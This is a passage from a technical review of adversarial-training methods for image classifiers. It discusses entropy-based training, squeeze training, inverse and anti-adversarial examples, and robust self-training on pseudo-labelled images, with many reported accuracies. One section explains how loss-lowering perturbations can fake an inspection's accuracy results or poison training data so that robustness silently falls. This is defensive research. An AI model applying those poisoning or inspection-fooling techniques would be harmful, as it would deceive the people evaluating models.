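The first term is the loss on the true label, the second is the entropy of the output, and c is the distance between the two images in the network's internal features. Because the method limits changes in features rather than in pixels, it can produce larger shifts than an ordinary attack. The network then trains on the altered images with their true labels.

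The most useful comparison is between the same procedure with and without the entropy term. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the term raised average accuracy over four architectures from 75.1% to 80.5%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary training and 72.8% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. The term also helped when test images differed more from the training images. Networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits classified photographs of house numbers with 35.7% accuracy without it and 42.0% with it. However, accuracy fell slightly on the fog, brightness and contrast corruptions.

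In *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) train on images altered to lower the network's confidence without changing its prediction. One version of their attack splits the probability between two classes, and another spreads it over all of them. Against ordinary misclassification attacks, their training matched or beat adversarial training while using half as many gradient steps.

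Neither study tested UAPs, so their results do not directly contradict Sun and colleagues, but they make it hard to argue that low entropy is a uniquely good property for training inputs. All three methods alter images in a direction that exposes a weakness and then train on the true label. Raising the output entropy of a correctly classified image moves it towards a decision boundary, and lowering the entropy of a hidden layer can push it across one. Lowering the output entropy usually does not move the image towards or across a boundary, and it is the only one of these changes that makes the model more confident in the ordinary sense.

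Adversarial training may already protect against that last kind of change. For two classes, Ledda and colleagues derive the best prediction for a network whose attacker can shift its probabilities by up to β:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

Here z is the true probability of class A given the image, and α is the probability the network should assign to it. If z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should output 0.74 instead of 0.9, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. An adversarially trained network is therefore less confident before an attack, so an attacker must change its output more to make it overconfident. This last step is an informal argument, but Ledda and colleagues report that tests on 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench support it. They draw the same conclusion about attacks that reduce confidence, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues find that adversarially trained networks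 remain vulnerable to those attacks.

### Per-image attacks

Sun and colleagues did not test Democratic Training against ordinary adversarial examples, which have a separate perturbation for each image. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that networks often misclassify PGD examples with high confidence, so low entropy is not unique to universal patterns, and Democratic Training might help here too. But that finding concerns the network's output, and Democratic Training's generator works on a hidden layer.

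A per-image attacker can also use UAPs, so the results for newly made UAPs limit how well the six repaired networks can resist per-image attacks. A per-image attack that searched well enough would succeed on at least 23.6% of images on average and leave adversarial accuracy no higher than 48.6%. The true figures are probably much worse for the defender, since the attacker could also tailor the perturbation to each image.

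Sun and colleagues leave to future work other types of attack, transformer networks, and the use of low-entropy inputs within adversarial training. There appears to be no independent replication so far, and no later UAP defence that reports a comparison with theirs. Attacks have also continued to improve. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* describes a way of making UAPs against a changing network and changing data instead of fixed ones, which should produce patterns that work more widely. This method was not among the five attacks Sun and colleagues tested.

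## The case for pairing loss-lowering and loss-raising perturbations

Collaborative examples already have a very low loss, so researchers who use them in training usually compare them with another version of the same image instead of training on their labels. These researchers argue that a steep drop in the loss near an image is as bad a sign as a steep rise. Either means that a change too small for a person to notice can greatly alter the network's output, so training should flatten the loss in both directions.

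For a linear classifier with two classes, the perturbation that lowers the loss most is the exact reverse of the one that raises it most, so making the loss less sensitive to one would also make it less sensitive to the other. Li and colleagues, who introduced the term "collaborative example", found that in deep networks the two perturbations point in opposite directions at the first step, but after many steps the angle between them settles near 90°. Two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, are also almost perpendicular. In an ordinary network, then, knowing the direction of one perturbation is little help in predicting the direction of the other. The two were more closely related in a network trained with TRADES.

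### Collaborative examples alone

Li and colleagues first tested whether valleys matter by leaving adversarial examples out of training altogether. They minimised

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x_col) ‖ f(x) )

This loss has the same two parts as the TRADES loss, but uses a collaborative example x_col in place of the adversarial one. The collaborative example is found with ten steps of size 2/255 inside a bound of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was much more accurate under PGD than an ordinary network, which scores about 0%. It was still much less accurate than a network trained with TRADES, and its robust overfitting was more severe, especially after epoch 80.

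Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, had used an almost identical objective for a different purpose, and their tables put numbers on the gap. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Weight of the second term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
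| Collaborative examples only | 5 | 91.3% | 23.3% |
| Collaborative examples only | 40 | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Collaborative examples only | 100 | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| TRADES | 5 | 82.1% | 53.3% |

TRADES is 12.5 points more robust at about the same clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues suggest that flattening the valleys limits how quickly the network's output can change, which gives some protection against changes in the harmful direction too.

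The gap varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, at 64% clean accuracy, collaborative examples gave 25.8% robust accuracy and TRADES gave 24.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one network trained with collaborative examples had higher clean accuracy (58.4% against 56.2%) and higher robust accuracy (20.7% against 17.8%) than a TRADES network. TRADES still reached the highest robust accuracy on both datasets when given a larger weight.

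These figures may overstate how much collaborative examples help. Li and colleagues observed moderate gradient masking in their method when they used one loss to search for perturbations and another for the training penalty. Accuracy rose under PGD but fell under stronger attacks. Tao and colleagues also used different losses, cross-entropy for the search and KL divergence for the penalty, and they tested their method only with PGD.

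### Squeeze training

Li and colleagues' full method, squeeze training, looks for a collaborative and an adversarial example of each image and penalises the difference between them:

min_θ Σ [ L(f(x), y) + β · max D( f(x′), f(x″) ) ]

Both x′ and x″ must lie within the bound around x. The true class must be at least as probable for x′ as for x, and at least as probable for x as for x″, so the search cannot return two adversarial examples or two collaborative ones. D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Li and colleagues tried three measures and got the best results with symmetric KL divergence, the average of the KL divergence in each direction.

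Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the original image, 0.98 on the collaborative example and 0.3 on the adversarial one. The symmetric KL divergences are:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Original and collaborative | 0.07 |
| Original and adversarial | 0.91 |
| Collaborative and adversarial | 1.61 |

Collaborative examples alone are a weak signal, partly because a network that is already fairly confident has little room to become more so. But a collaborative example adds a lot to the penalty when it is compared with an adversarial example. In general, squeeze training's penalty is at least as large as the one TRADES would compute with the same measure, because the original image can be one of the two images compared.

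TRADES uses some collaborative examples by accident, because it trains on the neighbour whose prediction differs most from the original's, and that neighbour can have a higher or lower loss than the original. Li and colleagues found that fewer than half of the neighbours TRADES used were collaborative, and that the share fell as training went on.

For each image, squeeze training works as follows:

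1. Make two copies of the image and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. Compute the loss on the original and both copies. Take the version with the highest loss as the adversarial example and the one with the lowest as the collaborative example.
3. Compute the difference D between their predictions, and its gradient with respect to the pixels of each.
4. Move both images one step in the direction that increases D, and project them back into the bound.
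5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the original image plus β times D.

Only step 2 of the search uses the true label. It also keeps the pair in the right order, since a step that increases D could otherwise push both images towards a higher loss.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 seven times with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives average clean and robust accuracy:

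| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Squeeze training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.78% / 47.63% | 82.41% / 49.37% | 83.10% / 50.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.27% / 24.60% | 57.94% / 24.71% | 58.44% / 25.61% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.21% / 45.96% | 90.20% / 49.51% | 90.68% / 50.54% |

The improvement over TRADES is about one point of robust accuracy, with slightly better clean accuracy. The robust accuracy gain is small but exceeds the noise, since the 95% confidence intervals on the CIFAR-10 robust accuracies are narrower than ±0.1 points. With a larger network, Wide ResNet-34-10, the gain in robust accuracy fell to 0.6 points.

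Squeeze training makes two altered images where TRADES makes one, so its gain could come from the extra computation. Li and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of attack steps in TRADES, which raised its robust accuracy only to 49.76% and lowered its clean accuracy. When they instead gave TRADES two altered images per original and averaged the penalty, robust accuracy was 49.47%. Squeeze training with half as many steps still reached 49.52%, with 84.37% clean accuracy. The gain therefore seems to come from the pairing.

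Squeeze training also helps when combined with other methods. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, raised TRADES to 50.31% and squeeze training to 51.23%. Li and colleagues report a further gain from combining squeeze training with extra unlabelled images.

### A confident neighbour as the target

In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) start from a different objection to TRADES, that its second term pulls the prediction on the altered image towards the prediction on the original even when the original prediction is wrong. They split the test images into an easy half and a hard half, and found that an adversarially trained network lost accuracy much faster on the hard half as the attack grew stronger.

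Their remedy is to replace the target. They alter the original image to lower its loss, call the result an inverse adversarial example, and pull the adversarial prediction towards the prediction on that image:

L(f(x_adv), y) + λ · KL( f(x_inv) ‖ f(x_adv) )

Suppose class 1 is correct, but the network outputs (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) on the original image and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the adversarial one. The second term of TRADES is minimized when the adversarial prediction matches the original one, which is still wrong. If the target is instead the network's prediction on the inverse example, say (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the correct class has the highest probability. The term also pushes the class 1 score up more strongly, because the gap between the target and adversarial probabilities for that class grows from 0.15 to 0.40.

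The network thus learns from one of its own confident predictions. Unlike in self-training, the developer needs the true label to make the inverse example, because the label determines which class the perturbation makes the network more confident in.

Making a separate inverse example for every image takes time, so Dong and colleagues recommend one shared perturbation per class, updated with a single step per batch. They limit inverse perturbations to 4/255, half the attack's limit. They also add a term that keeps the inverse example's internal features close to the original's and far from the adversarial example's. Late in training, they average each target with those from earlier epochs to smooth fluctuations. On a ResNet-18, an epoch took 2.20 minutes, compared with 2.57 for TRADES.

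These are the clean and robust accuracies they report for a ResNet-18, again under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Inverse adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% / 47.7% | 82.5% / 48.9% | 85.0% / 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4% / 23.2% | 54.4% / 23.1% | 59.6% / 25.7% |
| SVHN | 92.5% / 46.1% | 90.6% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 52.5% |

Compared with TRADES, most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is in clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset where robust accuracy also rose noticeably. HAT, another method for improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, had already reached 84.9% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the gain over the best earlier method there is tiny.

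It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the inverse examples. The basic version, with a separate inverse example for each image and no averaging, had 84.0% clean accuracy and 48.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is less robust than TRADES. Sharing perturbations within a class raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 47.6%. Adding the feature term and the averaging then raised robust accuracy to 49.1%. Dong and colleagues didn't try averaging the predictions on unaltered images, which might have helped by itself.

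A network trained with inverse examples was also less robust than a TRADES network against perturbations larger than the training bound of 8/255. Training with a larger bound removed this disadvantage. At 16/255, inverse adversarial training scored 21.8% under attack and TRADES 18.7%, with nearly equal clean accuracy.

Inverse targets can also improve forms of adversarial training that need less compute. They raised the clean accuracy of N-FGSM, which adds random noise and then takes a single attack step, from 80.3% to 81.9% and its robust accuracy from 48.2% to 49.8%, while adding about nine seconds per epoch. RS-FGSM, another one-step method, still failed at 10/255, with 0% robust accuracy with or without them.

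Dong and colleagues report that inverse perturbations still easily change their trained network's predictions. The network became somewhat more robust but kept its valleys, which counts against the idea that flattening them is necessary for robustness. Squeeze training may work partly for the reason Dong and colleagues give, because it also compares the adversarial example with a version of the image that the network is more likely to classify correctly.

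*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses both kinds of example and describes the inverse perturbation as moving an image towards the centre of its class. However, papers use the term "inverse" inconsistently. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), an "inverse adversarial example" is an image that the network still classifies correctly but with as little confidence as possible, which is close to the opposite.

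### Choosing a direction for each image

Squeeze training and inverse adversarial training treat every image alike. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, argue that some images should have their loss raised and others should have it lowered. They call the loss-lowered images anti-adversaries. (Some defences apply such perturbations to incoming images at test time instead.)

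The argument is clearest for wrong labels. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as "dog". An adversarial perturbation raises the loss on "dog" by making the image look even less like a dog to the network, so training pushes the network harder towards that label. An anti-adversarial perturbation makes the image look more like a dog to the network, so the loss becomes small and the wrong label has little effect on the weights.

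Zhou and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on two bell-shaped classes of equal width, one more common than the other. The best classifier's boundary lies closer to the centre of the rare class, because mistakes on the common class add more to the total error. Adversarial training with the same perturbation bound for both classes moves them towards each other, which makes them harder to separate and gives the difference in frequency more influence on the boundary.

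Take a single feature with class centres at −2 and 2, a standard deviation of 1, and one class three times as common as the other. Their model then gives these error rates on unaltered data:

| Training perturbations | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.4 for both | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.8 for rare and 0.4 for common | 3.5% | 1.4% |
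| Adversarial for rare, anti-adversarial for common, bound 0.2 for both | 2.7% | 1.9% |

Mixing loss-lowering and loss-raising perturbations narrows the gap most, and with smaller perturbations, as Zhou and colleagues claim. But the overall error rises slightly, from 1.9% to 2.1%. In this model the perturbations can only move the boundary toward one class or the other, and a developer could do the same by giving the rare class more weight in the loss. The theory is therefore a better argument that mixing improves fairness between classes than that it improves robustness.

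Nobody knows in advance which images need which treatment, so Zhou and colleagues train a second, small network to set separate weights for the adversarial and anti-adversarial terms for each image. Its six inputs include the image's loss, the entropy of the prediction and the frequency of the image's class. They train it on 300 correctly labelled images per class. When they corrupt some of the CIFAR-10 labels, it assigns most of the mislabelled images to the anti-adversarial side.

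The reported gains are enormous. The table gives natural and robust error on CIFAR-10, so lower is better, for a ResNet-18 variant under a ten-step attack at 8/255. The last column is for the version with gradient-based bounds:

| Training set | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.5% / 56.4% | 19.6% / 49.3% | 14.6% / 28.6% |
| 20% of labels wrong | 15.6% / 52.8% | 16.4% / 37.4% | 14.6% / 28.5% |
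| Largest class ten times the smallest | 20.1% / 62.9% | 23.6% / 47.4% | 15.8% / 30.0% |

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. A robust error of 28.6% means 71.4% robust accuracy, slightly above the 71.1% that a very large network achieved under AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for their small network. The comparison figures are also odd, since TRADES's robust error appears to be 12 points lower when a fifth of its training labels are corrupted. Zhou and colleagues took the baseline figures for the standard dataset from an earlier paper, so the rows may come from different test procedures.

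Based on an ablation, they attribute nearly all of the gain to the anti-adversaries. Robust error was 51.9% with only adversarial perturbations of varying size, and 28.7% with both loss-raising and loss-lowering perturbations, even with a fixed bound. An effect that large should be easy to confirm with a stronger attack. Until someone does, squeeze training's one-point gain is better evidence for using loss-lowering perturbations.

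### The same perturbations as an attack

Tao and colleagues studied loss-lowering perturbations as a threat. Someone who wanted a bad classifier to pass an inspection could correct its mistakes by adding hypocritical perturbations to the test images.

With a bound of 8/255, this raised the measured accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 100%. It also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on random labels from 9.8%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%, and that of a simple untrained network from 8.6% to 99.6%. An inspector would see nothing wrong with the images, and all the labels would be correct.

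Adversarial training only partly prevents this. The accuracy of a network trained on PGD examples rose from 84.1% to 96.9%, so the perturbations hid about four fifths of its mistakes. Tao and colleagues show mathematically that neither part of robust error, natural error or boundary error, depends on whether a perturbation could correct an existing mistake, so minimising robust error does not directly discourage such corrections. TRADES does somewhat better because it penalises changes to any prediction, right or wrong.

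Collaborative examples were the best remedy tested. At similar clean accuracy, hypocritical perturbations hid 69% of the mistakes made by a network trained with collaborative examples, compared with 77% for a TRADES network. This is a reason to train with collaborative examples even if they do little for ordinary robustness, but only for developers who cannot trust their test images.

Loss-lowering perturbations can do more lasting damage when they are in the training set. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 to lower the loss of a slightly robust network, and kept the true labels. They then ran standard adversarial training on the altered images with the same bound. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%, but clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%,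 so checking clean accuracy alone would not reveal the damage.

Planting loss-raising perturbations was much less harmful. One such method, Adversarial Poisoning, left robust accuracy at 46.13%.

Tao and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a classifier can use one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. Adversarial training moves the first class's average from 0.1 on clean data to −0.1, so the feature points to the wrong class. Using the feature in reverse would not help, because the attacker would push it the other way, so the classifier learns to ignore it.

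Now suppose someone has planted a loss-lowering shift of 0.2 in the training data. The feature's average starts at 0.3, and the attack used in adversarial training exactly cancels the planted shift, lowering the average only to 0.1. The feature still points to the right class, so the classifier learns to rely on it. At test time, without the planted shift, the average starts at 0.1, and an attacker can move it to −0.1.

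Squeeze training creates a similar shift but has the opposite effect, because it compares the collaborative and adversarial versions of an image. The feature is at 0.3 in the collaborative example and −0.1 in the adversarial one. With a weight of w on this feature, the classifier's scores for the two differ by 0.4w, and the penalty shrinks only as w approaches zero. With planted perturbations, the developer has no unaltered image for comparison, and training on the true label rewards the classifier for using whatever the attacker added. Squeeze training also generates new perturbations against the current weights at every update, so the network can't come to depend on a fixed pattern.

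Zhou and colleagues' anti-adversaries fall between these cases. The developer makes new ones, but the anti-adversarial term trains on them with their labels and without a comparison, so it could also strengthen weak features. Their reported robust errors still fell, which is another reason to test with a stronger attack.

A developer who suspects planted perturbations can train with a larger bound. If an attacker has moved each image by at most ε, a ball of radius 2ε around the altered image contains the whole ball of radius ε around the original, so a model that is robust within 2ε of the altered image is also robust within ε of the original. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, a bound of 14/255 worked best for standard adversarial training, restoring robust accuracy to 48.63% with 80.00% clean accuracy. The attack also depends on controlling most of the data. When 80% of the training images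 were clean, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 50.6%, practically the same as with entirely clean data.

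## The case for adversarial training on confident pseudo-labels

A single training run can use both confident predictions and adversarial examples. A model's confident predictions can serve as labels for unlabelled images, and adversarial perturbations can make those images hard enough to be worth training on. The model that supplies the labels has to be accurate but doesn't have to be robust, because it labels only unaltered images.

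Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call this combination robust self-training. They reason that robustness mostly requires a prediction to stay the same when the image changes slightly, and a developer can measure that without knowing the right answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples.
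2. Run it on the unaltered, unlabelled images and record its top class for each one as a pseudo-label.
3. Train a second classifier on both sets of images with a robust loss, using a weight w to set how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

The robust loss is the one from TRADES. Plain self-training uses an ordinary loss in the third step.

### Why robustness needs more images but not more labels

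Carmon and colleagues analyse a toy problem that earlier researchers had used to show that robustness takes more training data than accuracy. Each example has d features. In the simplest case, every feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a lot of random noise. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts a class from its sign. The weights are the average of the training examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class.

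If a classifier is trained on ten labelled examples with a billion features and noise with a standard deviation of 316, its weights average 1, but each has an error of about 100. Over a billion features these errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is right about 84% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the shifts add up instead of cancelling. They lower the score by about 32 per feature, while the real difference between the classes contributes only 1, so the classifier has no robustness.

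To become robust, it needs a small error in every single weight, which takes far more examples. If n₀ labels suffice for ordinary accuracy, the theorems give 4ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ labelled examples as enough for robustness. Alternatively, n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ unlabelled ones are enough. For the example above, that means:

| Goal | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
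| Error of at most one third, no attack | 10 | 0 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, labels only | 64,000 | 0 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, self-training | 10 | 4.6 million |

An earlier theorem shows that a method trained only on labelled examples can't do much better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than about 97 of them. Self-training gets past this limit because wrong pseudo-labels shrink all the weights by about the same factor. If 16% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the average weight falls from 1 to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Averaging over 4.6 million examples cuts the error in each weight to about 0.15. The attacker can then remove only about 0.27 per feature from a signal of 0.68.

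The proof shows how the data requirements grow, but it has little bearing on real photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, and at that size the proven minimum for robustness is smaller than n₀, so the theorem establishes no gap. The toy problem also shows that irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to one of the two classes, the classifier needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

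### Results with unlabelled images

CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that mostly fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. To find images that fit, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten classes plus "none of these", then used its scores to select 50,000 images for each of the ten. Robust self-training uses confidence only for this selection, and every selected image's pseudo-label then counts equally.

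They then trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on the 50,000 labelled images and the 500,000 new ones. Robust accuracy here is the result under the most effective attack they report for each network at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry objective, labelled images only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Plain self-training, 500,000 extra images | 96.4% | 0% |
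| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Both self-trained networks used the same extra images, but only the one trained on adversarial inputs became robust. The extra images added about seven points over TRADES. Using a fifth of them gave roughly half that gain. Strong data augmentation, which makes new versions of the labelled images, added essentially nothing.

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so the effect of pseudo-labels can be compared directly with that of true labels. Training on the 73,000 core images alone gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. The extra images are easier than the core ones, so the pseudo-labels were probably more accurate than usual.

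Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). They also tried a version without pseudo-labels, which applies only the second term of TRADES to the unlabelled images, and found that combining the two versions worked best. Training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gave 32.5% robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels.

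Their results with images from the web were more mixed. They took pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images whose search terms matched the CIFAR-10 classes, ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and kept the top ones. MultiTargeted is the stronger of the two attacks:

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Twenty-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
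| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

With 200,000 images, the gain is five points under the weaker attack but less than one under the stronger. A much deeper network trained on the same images reached 56.3% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images made all the results worse, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to more pictures from outside the ten classes.

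Carmon and colleagues took the same number of images from the same collection and gained seven points. The two procedures differ in several ways, but the selection rule is a likely cause of the difference in results. A classifier with a "none of these" class can reject a picture of a teapot, while one with only ten classes has to divide all its probability among them and may confidently assign the teapot to one of the ten.

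### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The example of alternating strips that motivated TRADES shows that such a loss can be unavoidable, but Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that on photographs it comes from having too few training images. A tiny perturbation doesn't change what a picture shows, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. Networks also seem large enough to represent one, since an adversarially trained network can classify all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly, with or without an attack. In their experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they trained on larger portions of CIFAR-10.

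It is still odd that adding correctly labelled examples should make a model worse. A follow-up by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explains this with a model that has three features. Suppose the right answer is always the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which wrongly include the second feature. If that feature has ten times the variance of the first, the mistake is expensive:

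| Method | Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| With the extra example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

Robust self-training also fits both examples, and among the weights that do, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to the ordinary model's. A large weight on the second feature would change many of these predictions, because that feature varies a lot in the unlabelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression, this method's error on unaltered data is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error is as low as possible.

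On CIFAR-10, the extra images recovered a little less than half of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The classifier that supplied Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labels had a clean accuracy of about 96%. TRADES was 11 points lower, and robust self-training was about 6 points lower.

### How good the pseudo-labels have to be

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argue in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* that wrong pseudo-labels are the method's bottleneck. They kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated the other 46,000 as unlabelled. A classifier trained on those 4,000 labelled about 73% of the rest correctly. They then varied the share of correct pseudo-labels directly, and both clean and robust accuracy rose as that share increased.

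Their remedy trains two networks together to agree on the unlabelled images, so that each can correct the other's mistakes. With this training alone, the networks gradually become identical and can no longer correct each other. To keep them different, each also trains on adversarial examples made against the other. The method raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90%, and adversarial training on the better labels produced more accurate and more robust classifiers.

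Uesato and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training can tolerate many wrong labels. They varied the error rate by changing how many images they used to train the labelling classifier. It mislabelled 48% of the remaining images when trained on 500 and 7% when trained on 20,000. Robust accuracy barely changed between 7% and 23% wrong labels, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points above the best method without unlabelled images. They think the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction steady when a picture changes slightly, which it can learn even if the picture's label is wrong. In ordinary self-training, by contrast, accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for each additional point of label error.

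The two findings are compatible if label errors start to do harm when around a quarter of the labels are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of Zhang, Han and colleagues' first classifier. A developer with only a few thousand labels should therefore improve the pseudo-labels first. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the choice of images probably matters more.

### From web images to generated ones

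These results date from 2019. On RobustBench, Carmon and colleagues' network has 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points lower than in their own tests. Some later work improved the loss in the third step. Li and colleagues, for example, report that squeeze training combines well with robust self-training. Robust self-training also needs many images that resemble the labelled ones, and the larger change is that researchers now make these with generative models instead of searching the web.

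In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used generated images to train a network with the same architecture as Carmon and colleagues' network. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) lists its accuracy as 63.4% under AutoAttack and 87.5% on clean images. Other parts of the training had changed too, so generated images may explain only some of the four-point gain in robust accuracy. Lee and Chung also list a much larger network from 2024, also trained on generated images, with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is higher than the 71.1% on CodeSOTA's list, and its clean accuracy fits the argument that enough images can remove most of the trade-off.

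### Keeping only recognisable images

Adversarial training can also use confidence to select inputs when every image has a true label. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses confidence to discard images that no longer match their labels.

Their method builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the classifier labels a share p of the copies correctly and the noise has standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 97.7%, this guaranteed radius is 2.0. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size. Most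 classifiers do badly on noisy images, so developers can add a denoiser that cleans each copy before the classifier sees it. With heavy noise, however, the denoiser sometimes replaces the original object with one from a different class.

For each training image, Jang and colleagues make several noisy copies and denoise them. They apply two rules:

- The classifier trains on a denoised copy only if it already assigns that copy to the true class. If no copy passes, it trains on the one with the highest score for that class.
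- The classifier trains on adversarial versions of the copies only if all of them pass.

They repeat the check throughout training, because the classifier gets better at recognising denoised images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 29.5% for the best earlier denoising method to 39.4%, although Jang and colleagues used a smaller classifier and updated only 1% of its weights. The earlier method did not fine-tune its classifier on ImageNet, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning in general. An ablation on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 separates the rules:

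| Fine-tuning | Certified accuracy, radius 0 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All copies, no adversarial loss | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| Filter on the adversarial loss only | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| Both filters | 48.1% | 32.5% |
| Filter on the ordinary loss only | 11.2% | 10.2% |

Without the filter on the adversarial loss, the classifier did little better than guessing among ten classes. The filter on the ordinary loss matters much less, and it lowers accuracy at radius 0 by four points, perhaps because it also discards valid images that are hard to classify.

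### Giving more weight to uncertain images

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, use confidence in the opposite direction. CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it has no labelled examples of. They fine-tuned it on adversarial examples from Tiny-ImageNet and added this term to the usual cross-entropy:

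(1 − p_y) · KL( P_adv ‖ P_clean )

Here P_adv is the new model's prediction on the adversarial image, p_y is the probability it gives the true class, and P_clean is the original CLIP's prediction on the unaltered image. The weight is 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and 0.8 when p_y is 0.2, so the image the model is less certain about counts eight times as much for the same divergence. Another term keeps the new model's internal features close to the original's.

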